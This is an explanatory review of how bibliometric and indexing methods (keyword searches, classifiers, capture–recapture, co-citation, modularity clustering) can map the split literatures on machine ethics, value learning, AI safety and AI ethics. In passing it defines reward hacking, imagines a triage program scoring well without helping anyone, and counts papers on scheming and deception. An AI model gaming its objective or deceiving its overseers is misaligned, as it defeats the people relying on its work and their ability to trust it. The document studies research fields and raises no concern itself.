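# Mapping the fragmented literatures on machine morality with bibliometric and indexing methods

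## The research on machine morality and the ways it can be split

Machine morality is the problem of getting computers and robots to act acceptably when their choices can help or harm people. Philosophers, logicians, roboticists and machine learning researchers all work on it. They publish in different places and use different words, so two papers on the same question can easily have no references, authors, venues or key terms in common and never cite each other. Fragmentation is the degree to which this happens. Statistical methods can measure it and shared subject indexes can reduce it, but both require deciding which bodies of work to compare. This is difficult for machine morality because the names of the fields overlap and the same papers appear under several of them.

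### The literatures

Machine ethics is research on building machines that make or follow moral judgements. It grew out of philosophy and symbolic AI, the tradition of programs that reason with explicit rules. In their edited volume *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe the aim as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas they might meet, so that they act responsibly through their own decisions. Wallach and Allen argue in *Moral machines* (2009) that full moral agency may be a long way off, but that engineers should already start working on "functional morality", meaning agents with some basic ethical sensitivity.

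*Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes two broad ways to build a moral agent. In a top-down design, the builder picks an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism (the right act is the one with the best total consequences), and the system uses it to evaluate each option. In a bottom-up design, the agent tries things out, earns rewards for praiseworthy behaviour, and acquires its morality by learning or simulated evolution. Wallach saw problems with both designs. Philosophers have never agreed on one adequate theory, and nobody knows quite what goal a learning system should evolve towards. In practice, logic-based methods seem to have dominated the field, according to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026).

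Value alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical question of how to encode values or principles in an agent so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative question of which ones to encode. He doubts that engineers can solve the technical question first and add the values later. Reinforcement learning, for instance, trains an agent to maximise total reward, which fits utilitarianism rather well but may fit a theory of rights badly, since rights rule out some acts however high the total. If Gabriel is right, engineers who never read moral philosophy may settle part of the normative question without noticing.

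Value learning, usually called reward learning in technical work, covers methods by which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback. The standard early reference is Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function, which gives a number for each step the agent takes, is fixed in advance. The agent looks for a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) with the highest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and looks for a reward function that would make it so. Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always has more than one member, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so an algorithm needs a further rule for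 choosing among them.

Later methods rely on people's judgements as well as their conduct. In *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe the typical method for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare alternative answers from a chat model, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to give answers that score highly.

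Much of the writing on alignment never goes through a journal or conference. Researchers post it on public web forums, chiefly LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and readers reply in comments. A typical example is Alex Turner's 2022 post, which argues against dividing alignment into an "outer" problem (specifying the right goal) and an "inner" problem (getting the system to adopt it). Forum arguments like this sometimes reach the academic literature. Ji and colleagues cite Turner for the objection that the division defines problems nobody needs to solve to succeed at alignment.

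### Many names for one subject

Segun (2020), in *From machine ethics to computational ethics*, credits the term "machine ethics" to Mitchell Waldrop, who called for a theory of it in a 1987 article. Colin Allen and colleagues introduced the term "artificial moral agents" in 2000. By 2007 Wallach could list four names for the subject: machine ethics, machine morality, artificial morality and computational morality. Segun gives six alternatives to "machine ethics". Two of them, machine morality and artificial morality, are on Wallach's list, and the other four (computational ethics, moral machines, safe AI and friendly AI) bring the total across both lists to eight.

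These terms are not perfect synonyms. Segun finds no difference in use between "machine morality", "moral machines" and "machine ethics", but "friendly AI" usually refers to systems that are smarter and faster than people, and "safe AI" to the safety of robots that make morally weighty decisions. His main complaint is that writers conflate machine ethics with robot ethics. He would reserve "robot ethics" for the design and use of robots, their rights, and relations between people and machines, and leave questions about a machine's own moral capacities to machine ethics. Others divide the fields differently. The philosopher Peter Asaro, for example, counts the design of robots that act ethically as part of robot ethics. Segun proposes "computational ethics" as the name for the project of embedding ethics in AI systems. That phrase is already on his list of loose synonyms, so the proposal gives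 an old name a narrower meaning, and searchers now have to know which sense an author intends.

The term "value alignment" is also used inconsistently. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that some writers call the same problem "AI alignment" or "agent alignment". Ji and colleagues reserve "value alignment" for the part of alignment that involves moral and ethical considerations, but note that other authors use it for alignment in general. They also use "moral alignment" for a system's adherence to moral standards. Gabriel points out that "value" can stand for instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values in the strict sense, and that an agent that served one of these could fail another. Ji and colleagues also separate "value learning", which they list under agent foundations, a mathematical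 line of work on what it is to be an agent, from inverse reinforcement learning, which they cover in a chapter on learning from feedback.

Researchers also classify whole fields differently. Ji and colleagues treat machine ethics as the branch of alignment that instils specifically moral values, and they count alignment as a large part of AI safety. Segun and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* both treat machine ethics as a subarea of the ethics of AI. A paper on teaching a robot to keep promises therefore belongs to safety under one scheme and to ethics under the other, and anyone who counts links between "safety" and "ethics" has to choose where to put it.

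### Ethics for machines and ethics for their makers

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety community to philosophical worries about machines beyond human control, which it turned into technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The ethics community draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and works on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for the historical inequities that the system has absorbed and spread.

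Machine ethics is distinct from the ethics of making and using AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, from AI systems as subjects, whose own ethics is the topic of machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson draw nearly the same distinction, between ethics for machines and ethics for the people who use them.

Suppose a hospital installs a program that decides which patients doctors see first. An AI ethics researcher would ask whether it serves some groups of patients worse, and who is responsible if it does. A safety researcher would worry that the program might find a way to score well without helping anyone. A machine ethicist would ask how the program should weigh one patient's claim against another's, and a value learning researcher would ask how to infer those weights from the past decisions of good doctors. We can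 infer very little about the gap between the machine ethics and value learning communities from a measured gap between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. Most existing measurements concern AI ethics and AI safety, so there is a strong temptation to apply them to the other two fields.

Machine ethics and value learning differ in scope and, more deeply, in justification. Value learning includes preferences with no moral content, such as where somebody likes the cups kept, whereas machine ethics deals only with moral values. People's behaviour shows what they want, but they may want the wrong things. Gabriel argues that learning from human conduct therefore cannot settle what a machine ought to do, since someone must still decide whose conduct to learn from and whether to leave out, say, the manifestly unethical. A single project can still belong fully to both fields. An agent that learned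 good conduct by watching a moral expert would do so, and Wallach's bottom-up designs were already close to this.

The difference between machine ethics and value alignment may be smaller still. Knoks and Slavkovik think it remains to be seen whether there is any fundamental disagreement between them, and note that a machine aligned with human values would count as an artificial moral agent by the standards of machine ethics. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes the two more sharply, saying that many alignment scholars have turned away from building systems that are moral in themselves, because of the technical and ethical difficulties, and instead try to teach or encode values.

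Machine ethics is also divided internally. Work on the ethical behaviour of reinforcement learning agents has to some extent diverged from the traditional field, according to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). Knoks and Slavkovik say the newer work reasons roughly that moral good is one more goal and a reward function can express any goal, so standard training will produce a moral agent. They call this sensible but very general, and complain that its followers typically overlook moral philosophy. Researchers usually let people train the agent or give it feedback without examining whether the training or feedback is suitable. The only justification available for such an agent's act is that it maximised the agent's reward. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises technical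 work on value alignment for often ignoring the normative side, though neither criticism is accompanied by citation counts.

Work in all of these fields can also be divided by form of publication rather than subject, into academic papers and forum posts. A post may have hyperlinks instead of a reference list and a pseudonym instead of the author's name, and its argument may later reappear in a conference paper. Roytburg and Miller built their collection from conference proceedings, which excludes forum posts. A missing link between two groups in such a collection may mean that they ignore each other, or only that they talk in places the collection doesn't cover.

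### Four kinds of split

Two literatures can be split by citation, when papers in each seldom cite papers in the other; by co-authorship, when researchers in one seldom write with researchers in the other; by venue, when their papers appear in different journals and conferences; and by vocabulary, when their papers use different words for the same thing. They can be split in some of these ways but not others.

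AI safety and AI ethics share venues to a fair degree. Roytburg and Miller drew papers of both kinds from twelve conferences, nine of them general meetings on machine learning or language processing. Yet over four in five collaborations are within one community. Both communities write about "alignment", but safety researchers mean a problem of control and ethics researchers mean a problem of justice. Both also worry that nobody can see how a model reaches its outputs, but one calls the remedy "interpretability" and the other calls it "transparency". Vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of whether two papers address the same subject.

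Citations can connect work on machine ethics with work on value learning. Gabriel cites both a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach on artificial morality and Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning. The two papers have no author in common and share hardly any vocabulary. Ng and Russell suggest that their method could help a machine acquire skilled behaviour, or help scientists work out what reward a natural system is optimising, so a search for "moral" or "ethics" would probably miss their paper. Gabriel's is only one article, and we would need to count citations to find out whether many others make the same connection.

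Whether to measure splits in co-authorship or in citation depends partly on how a field works. Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship because writing a paper together shows full engagement with a colleague's research, whereas citations are noisy and an imperfect sign of how readers received a work. Their choice is reasonable for machine learning conference papers, since their collection has 3.2 authors for every paper. It is much less reasonable for philosophy, where Wallach, Segun and Gabriel each wrote alone. A co-authorship network would show no links for their three articles, however widely they had read. Citation therefore looks like the better measure for comparisons that involve machine ethics.

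Sorting papers by venue has its own weakness, since work in one field may appear in several venues. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) published *Why Machine Ethics?* in an IEEE magazine on intelligent systems, and Wallach's article of the following year appeared in *AI & Society*. Sorting by venue would separate these two articles, although they share an author and a subject.

### Measuring links and making them

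Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications through their reference lists, authors' names, venues, titles and abstracts. Indexing assigns subject terms to publications, usually from an agreed list, so that people can find them whatever words the authors used. Indexing creates new links between publications, while bibliometrics measures the links that already exist. If an indexer gives the paper on artificial morality and the paper on inverse reinforcement learning the same subject term, a student who looks up that term will find both. A citation map will not change unless people who found the two papers together go on to cite them together, which takes years and may not happen. A map made from the index terms would show the papers as neighbours at once, but only because the indexer gave them the same term. Evidence that indexing had brought two literatures closer would therefore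 have to come from citations, authorship or some other record that the indexer did not write.

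## Choosing the papers to map

Every bibliometric study begins with a corpus, the set of papers it will analyse. Papers outside the corpus have no links on the map, so a bad choice can create a false gap between two fields or hide a real one. Five works make a useful test of the usual selection methods: Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning (2000), the magazine article *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Wallach's article in *AI & Society* (2007), Wallach and Allen's book *Moral machines* (2009) and Turner's forum post on inner and outer alignment (2022). A corpus for studying the split between machine ethics and value learning ought to contain all five, but most methods miss several of them.

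### From keywords to language models

The simplest method is to search a database for keywords. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for eleven topics, including AI ethics and value alignment. They adjusted their queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, a measure called precision. The search's recall, the share of all relevant papers that it found, is unknown. Tuning for precision usually lowers recall, because the quickest way to remove irrelevant results is to drop the looser search terms.

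Roytburg and Miller tested recall and found that their keywords picked up 91% of a hand-labelled set of safety papers and 80% of a matching set of ethics papers. But the test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so recall is probably worse for papers with unusual vocabulary. The keyword lists they print include "machine ethics" but not "artificial moral agents", "value alignment", "value learning" or "inverse reinforcement learning".

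Keyword searches of general databases do find philosophy. The AI ethics articles that Juric and colleagues found appeared most often in *AI and Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, and books and book chapters made up nearly 7% of their documents. But the results depend on the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, required an AI term plus a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or author's keywords. That search would miss an article on moral agents that used none of those three stems there, and probably Ng and Russell's paper too. It would also miss Turner's post, since the review did not cover LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum.

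Another method is to choose venues and take every paper they published. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took all 1,775 papers published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended their earlier collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, reaching 1,780. The near-equal totals are not evidence that the fields are the same size. They also selected the ethics papers by venue and the safety papers largely by who wrote them, so some of the contrast between the two sets may come from the selection. A list of conferences also leaves out books and philosophy journals, which contain much of the work on machine ethics.

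Researchers can also use snowballing, which starts from a few seed papers and follows citations backwards through their reference lists and forwards to later papers that cite them. It doesn't depend on vocabulary, and it can reach a book or forum post if somebody has cited it. A review protocol on forest policy, *Evidence of anticipatory forest use behaviours under policy introduction*, compared methods on 24 articles already known to be relevant. Snowballing found 17, a keyword search found 12, and the two together found 20. The methods can also produce very different collections. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), a review of harms from large AI models, snowballing had found only 11 of the 114 papers that came from a database search.

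However, snowballing has a serious flaw for a study of fragmentation, because it finds papers through the same links that the study is meant to count. Seeds from reinforcement learning may never lead to a machine ethics article, and every paper they do lead to will be connected to them because of how it was found. Starting from Gabriel's article would reach both literatures, since it cites both, but the map might then make them look closer than they are. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their network partly because they saw no feasible way to find all the relevant ones without following network links, which would have distorted the result.

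A trained classifier learns from examples which papers belong. *How we define AI safety* describes one from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Staff wrote a definition and used it to label articles. They then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and other clues such as publication year, and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%. They used these rules to roughly label a training set, trained a model on those labels, and ran it on English-language AI articles. The resulting corpus is broad, with about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*.

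ETO's definition covers only part of machine ethics. It includes work on making AI systems implement a specific conception of ethics, but excludes normative arguments about what that conception should be. It would probably include a paper on keeping an AI system to utilitarian values, and probably exclude one arguing that developers should prefer utilitarianism to its rivals. In CSET's public dataset, the safety classifier also covers only works published after 2009 that another classifier has already marked as AI, computer vision, robotics or language processing. This excludes Wallach's article, which is too old, and may exclude purely philosophical papers. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) avoided hand labelling by training on the subject tags that authors choose for their own preprints. They reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85 across all subjects, but their method only works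 for subjects that have their own tag.

Recent studies use a large language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts, following written definitions. Unlike a keyword search, the model can use context to distinguish statistical bias from social bias. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, classified 55,794 conference papers this way, and another post, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. But the model can only classify the papers it is given, and these often come from a list of venues. A pool limited to conference proceedings from 2020 onwards would miss all five test works, because four are too old and the fifth is a forum post.

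### A count of 69,290 conference papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected 69,344 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. Four machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of them, three language processing conferences 21.1%, and three ethics conferences 2.5%.

A language model put each paper in one of four classes. AI ethics meant research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. AI safety meant work that aims to understand highly capable systems, keep them aligned and under control, and prevent misuse or catastrophe. The third class was reliability and explainability for narrow or deployed models, and the fourth was general machine learning. Further rules settled borderline cases. For instance, interpretability research that gives general insight into how models reason went to safety, while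 explanations aimed at the people affected by a system went to ethics. Silva and Oduro call these definitions their main design decision, since the model did not learn from the data what counts as safety.

The sorting took two passes. The first was deliberately lenient, because the second could remove papers kept by mistake but not recover those dropped by mistake. It kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers. The second pass used a longer prompt to assess how central the concern was to each paper and removed papers where it was only a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

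The scheme has no class for machine morality. Philosophical work on machine ethics probably falls under "normative and philosophical foundations", an ethics subdomain with 313 papers. Value learning probably falls under safety, mostly in alignment training (398 papers) or scalable oversight (113). Anyone using these labels to study the two literatures would therefore find them split between ethics and safety, even if their papers cite each other.

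To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a second model, from a different family, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first pass, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough in the second. The 85% is less impressive than it looks. Most papers pass that test, so two models guessing in the same proportions would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

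κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 for the first pass but only 0.46 for centrality. The centrality figure implies that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. Another statistic, which is more reliable when categories are lopsided, gives 0.79. One of the authors then judged 131 disagreements between the models and agreed with the original model in 96. This check can't catch papers that both models got wrong.

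On these labels, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025. Machine learning and language conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers, and the three ethics conferences published only 63. Those machine learning and language conferences also published about 97.5% of all the papers in the corpus, so the split doesn't show that safety researchers avoided ethics venues. Safety papers were 3.7% of the papers at the ethics conferences and 3.1% at the others, so they were, if anything, slightly over-represented at ethics venues. Ethics papers were much more concentrated at the ethics conferences, although 65.8% of them still appeared at the machine learning and language conferences.

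Safety and ethics papers used very different evidence. Automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, featured in 93.8% of safety papers and 68.5% of ethics papers. Data from human participants featured in 1.1% and 9.8%, deployed systems in 0.8% and 4.8%, and audits in 0.4% and 4.9%. The abstracts of 11.3% of safety papers and 77.8% of ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups. The definition of ethics partly explains this last gap, since it is about such harms. The gaps in evidence are more informative because the definitions don't require safety papers to rely on benchmarks.

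Silva and Oduro use these results to argue that the definition of safety leading AI developers have adopted determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro concede that their rules classify most work on social bias as ethics, so they also recorded which vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm, regardless of its class. Of 254 papers focused on race, 3 described the harm in safety terms. This is better evidence for their view, though it doesn't show why researchers choose the terms they do.

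They also found just 28 safety papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and concluded that the risks used to make the public case for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also found few papers on several of these topics, but warns that much safety work appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts. A conference corpus is therefore a poor guide to how much of that work exists.

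### Why two counts of the same conferences disagree

Roytburg and Miller covered nine of the same ten conferences over the same years, apart from two missing 2025 proceedings. They found nearly as many "pure safety" papers (2,874) as "pure ethics" papers (2,959), plus 609 mixed papers. Silva and Oduro found almost two ethics papers for every safety paper.

One difference is in how the teams labelled a paper. Roytburg and Miller kept papers that matched at least one keyword, used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, and then scored the rest by keyword share:

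score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper that scores 1 is classed as pure safety, one that scores 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. An abstract on fair lending might contain "algorithmic fairness", "disparate impact" and "distributional shift". The first two are ethics keywords and the third is a safety keyword, so the paper scores 1/3 and counts as mixed. A model that must pick one class by main focus would classify it as ethics. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", so an ordinary sentence about method can turn a pure ethics paper into a mixed one.

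But the 609 mixed papers are too few to explain the disagreement. Even if all of them were counted as ethics papers, there would be 2,874 safety papers and 3,568 ethics papers, which is still far from two to one.

The definition of safety matters more. Roytburg and Miller count robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability as safety, while Silva and Oduro put most of these under reliability. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. The rows below are Roytburg and Miller's categories, and the percentages show where Silva and Oduro's first pass put the same papers.

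| Original category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The teams largely agree about ethics but hardly at all about safety. If explainability counts as safety, as it does for Roytburg and Miller, the original categories contain 2,226 safety papers and 2,091 ethics papers, a ratio of 1.06 to 1. Silva and Oduro's new classes divide the same papers into roughly 680 on safety and 1,940 on ethics, or 0.35 to 1. Adding their reliability class back to safety raises the ratio to about 0.78 to 1. Most of the remaining difference comes from papers that Silva and Oduro classify as general machine learning because, they say, these papers use safety words in another sense, as in "conservative"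 reinforcement learning.

The difference in coverage has the opposite effect. Roytburg and Miller lacked the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and 59% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers date from 2025. With those proceedings, Roytburg and Miller's count would probably have included a larger share of safety papers.

The LessWrong study *How much of ML research is about AI safety* puts safety at 6.1% of papers at three machine learning conferences in 2025, close to Silva and Oduro's 6.4% across ten. But both studies used DeepSeek models and a separate class for reliability, so the match doesn't show that their definition is the right one. The choice of definition also affects which collaborations count as crossing between safety and ethics in a co-authorship network.

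### Estimating what the searches missed

Nobody has a complete list of papers on machine morality, so nobody can calculate the recall of a search directly. Capture–recapture gives an estimate. Biologists devised it for counting animals: catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to literature searches. Suppose that a literature has N papers, that search A finds N_A of them and search B finds N_B, and that N_AB papers turn up in both. If the searches are independent and every paper is equally easy to find, then A should find the same share of B's papers as of the whole literature:

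N_AB / N_B ≈ N_A / N, and so N ≈ N_A × N_B / N_AB

Suppose search A finds 400 papers and search B finds 300, with 100 in common. A found a third of B's papers, so it presumably found a third of the whole literature, which would then have 400 × 300 / 100 = 1,200 papers. Together the searches found 600 different papers, so they missed another 600. Webster and Kemp's more exact formulas give 605 missing papers, with a standard deviation of about 86.

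The method suits two people screening the same set of abstracts. In one medical review, the two screeners found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 found by both, and Webster and Kemp estimate that the screeners together missed about four. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) proposes using such estimates to decide when to stop searching.

The estimate is too high when each search favours a different vocabulary. Suppose the literature has 1,000 papers, of which 500 use the language of machine ethics and 500 use the language of value learning. Search A uses moral terms and finds 300 of the first group and 100 of the second. Search B uses terms about rewards and finds 100 of the first group and 200 of the second. If the searches are independent within each group, they share 300 × 100 / 500 = 60 papers in the first and 100 × 200 / 500 = 40 in the second. The totals are again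 400, 300 and 100, so the formula again gives 1,200, which is now 200 too many. B finds 30% of all the papers but only 25% of those that A found. The overlap is therefore smaller than it would be if the searches were independent across the whole literature, and dividing by it gives a larger estimate.

Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct answer of 500 each, but that requires knowing which group each paper belongs to. From the totals alone, a small overlap could mean that the literature is large or that it is divided. If two searches have no papers in common, the formula gives an infinite estimate for the size of the literature.

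The estimate can just as easily be too low. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that this happens when anything found by one count is more likely to be found by the other. In literature searches, it happens when both searches miss the same obscure items. The forest policy test is a small example. Citation chasing found 17 of the known articles and keywords found 12, with 9 in common, so the formula gives about 22.7 when the true number was 24. Of the four articles that both methods missed, two were in no bibliographic database and two did not mention the topic in their titles or abstracts. Two database searches could easily miss forum posts and older books on machine morality in the same way.

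Both errors are likely for machine morality, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A third search can help check whether the first two are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews work that faces the same problem with hospital records, and it strongly recommends at least three sources. The reference lists of books such as *Moral machines* would be a better third source than another keyword search, which would not help much because it could miss the same works as the first two. A work can appear in a reference list without being in any database or using any particular word.

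## Citation maps of machine ethics, AI ethics and value learning

A citation map shows papers as points and uses their references to draw links between them. Researchers then use an algorithm to find clusters, which are groups of papers with many links to each other and few to papers outside the group. If machine ethics and value learning are separate literatures, they should appear as separate clusters. Whether they do depends partly on the kind of link used and on how finely the algorithm divides the map.

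### Three ways to link papers

Direct citation links two papers when one cites the other. *Mapping scientific communities at scale* (2025) notes that the link has a direction, because an author can cite somebody who never cites back. Value alignment papers might regularly cite machine ethics papers without being cited in return, and a map that ignored direction would hide this.

Bibliographic coupling, which M. M. Kessler introduced in 1963, links two papers by the number of references they share. Co-citation links two works by the number of later papers that cite both. Henry Small proposed it in *Co-citation in the Scientific Literature* (1973).

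Gabriel's article on value alignment is an example of all three. It cites both Ng and Russell's paper and the 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, which creates two direct links and gives the two older papers one co-citation. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) also cites the 2005 paper, so it shares at least one reference with Gabriel's article and the two are coupled.

A paper's references are fixed when it is published, so researchers can immediately measure its bibliographic coupling with earlier papers. Co-citations take longer, because two new papers have none until a third paper cites both and a database indexes it. Co-citation maps are therefore always somewhat out of date, which is a serious problem in a field that changes as quickly as alignment.

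White and Griffith (1981), in *Author Cocitation*, mapped authors instead of papers. For each pair of authors, they counted the papers that cited at least one work by each, and the resulting map of 39 information scientists showed groups that resembled schools of thought. Pooling a person's works gives larger counts, which helps in a small field, but it also mixes everything that person wrote. Web of Science, the database behind most of these studies, exports reference lists that name only the first author of each cited work. An author map made from these lists therefore credits the inverse reinforcement learning paper to Andrew Ng alone, and the position of his coauthor, Stuart Russell, depends entirely on other works.

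One long survey can create thousands of co-citations. The alignment survey by Ji and colleagues, for example, includes a section on formal machine ethics that covers methods based on logic, reinforcement learning and game theory. If such a survey cites 50 works from each of two fields, it creates 50 × 50 = 2,500 co-cited pairs between them. These pairs show that one team has read both literatures, but a careless count could make such reading look widespread.

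### Correcting for fame

Famous works collect many co-citations simply because so many papers cite them. The usual correction is the cosine:

s_ij = c_ij / √(c_i c_j)

Here c_ij is the number of papers that cite both works, and c_i and c_j are the numbers of papers that cite work i and work j. If two works have 100 citations each and 4 papers cite both, the score is 4 / √(100 × 100) = 0.04. If 40 papers cite both, it is 0.40.

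Now suppose 50 papers cite both a machine ethics article and a general AI textbook. The article has 100 citations and the textbook has 10,000. The raw count of 50 is higher than in either of the other cases, but the cosine is only 50 / √(100 × 10,000) = 0.05.

The cosine doesn't fully solve the problem of shared classics. A paper on machine ethics and one on value learning may both cite Alan Turing's 1950 article on machine intelligence and have nothing else in common. Suppose a corpus has 300 papers from one field and 1,000 from the other, and a tenth of each cite Turing's article. That one reference couples 30 × 100 = 3,000 pairs of papers across the fields. Each link is weak, but together they could make separate fields look joined. A sensible check is to remove the most-cited works, or give them less weight, and see whether the fields still look joined.

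### How an algorithm decides what counts as one field

A clustering algorithm needs a measure of how good a division is. The most common one is modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It compares the share of links that fall inside clusters with the share that would fall there by chance:

Q = Σ_c [ L_c / m − γ (D_c / 2m)² ]

The sum runs over all clusters. The map has m links, and L_c of them lie inside cluster c. D_c is the total number of link ends belonging to the cluster's members, so a link inside the cluster counts twice. The squared term comes from a null model, a randomised version of the map in which every paper keeps its number of links but the links go to random partners. The resolution parameter γ sets the weight of that chance level. Its standard value is 1, and higher values favour smaller clusters.

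The choice of γ can determine whether two fields appear as one cluster or two. In a hypothetical map with 4,000 links, machine ethics and value learning each have 90 internal links and 10 links to the rest of the map, and 10 links connect the two fields. Each field then has 2 × 90 + 10 + 10 = 200 link ends. As a single cluster, they would have 190 internal links and 400 link ends, and would contribute 190/4,000 − γ(400/8,000)² to the total. As two clusters, they would contribute 2 × [90/4,000 − γ(200/8,000)²]. The algorithm uses whichever grouping contributes more.

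| Links in the whole map | γ | Contribution as one field | Contribution as two fields | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.0450 | 0.0438 | One field |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.0400 | 0.0413 | Two fields |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1500 | 0.1600 | Two fields |

The last row has the same two fields, with the same links, on a smaller map. By chance, the fields would have 200 × 200 / 8,000 = 5 links between them on the large map and 20 on the small one. They have 10 on both, which is twice the chance level on the large map and half the chance level on the small one. The algorithm merges the two fields whenever the ratio of actual links to chance links is greater than γ.

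Whether machine ethics and value learning form one cluster or two depends on the resolution parameter γ and on how much other research the map includes, so the question is a poor one. The ratio of actual to expected links between the two fields is more informative because it gives a degree of separation, but it also depends on the rest of the map.

### Which kind of link works best

Boyack and Klavans (2010), in *Co-citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation*, compared the three methods on 2,153,769 biomedical articles from 2004 to 2008. They judged each method by whether papers in the same cluster used similar words and whether papers funded by the same grant were clustered together. Bibliographic coupling did slightly better than co-citation on both tests, and direct citation was by far the worst. A hybrid of coupling and shared words did better than all three on both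 tests, though its result on the word test is unsurprising because it clusters papers partly by their words.

Five years is a short window for direct citation, because many of the works that a paper cites will be older than that. In 2017 the same researchers came to a different conclusion in *Which Type of Citation Analysis Generates the Most Accurate Taxonomy of Scientific and Technical Knowledge?*, finding that direct citation did best. They assumed that each article with at least 100 references covers a real topic, and measured how far its references were concentrated in a few clusters.

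More recently, Ahlgren, Chen, Colliander and van Eck (2020), in *Enhancing Direct Citations*, clustered a large set of medical papers in seven ways and compared the results with subject terms that professional indexers had given the papers, a standard that doesn't come from citations. An extended form of direct citation, which also uses links that run through works outside the set, did best. Co-citation came last and plain direct citation second to last.

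All three tests covered medicine or science at large, so their results may not apply to a small field that is partly philosophy. Still, extended direct citation looks promising for machine ethics, where many important works are books that journal databases leave out. Most published studies of AI ethics use co-citation, which has a weaker record.

### Reward learning among the robots

The best-known citation map of AI safety is now mainly of historical interest. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used the Map of Science to look for work on robustness (systems that keep working under attack or in new conditions), interpretability and reward learning. CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, built the map, which at that time grouped papers by their citations.

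They began with keywords, among them "value learning", "inverse reinforcement learning" and "human feedback", and found 42 clusters where at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. Finally, they checked a random sample of papers from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster where fewer than 40% seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. All five dropped at the last step had come up under interpretability, so the three on reward learning were kept.

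| Cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
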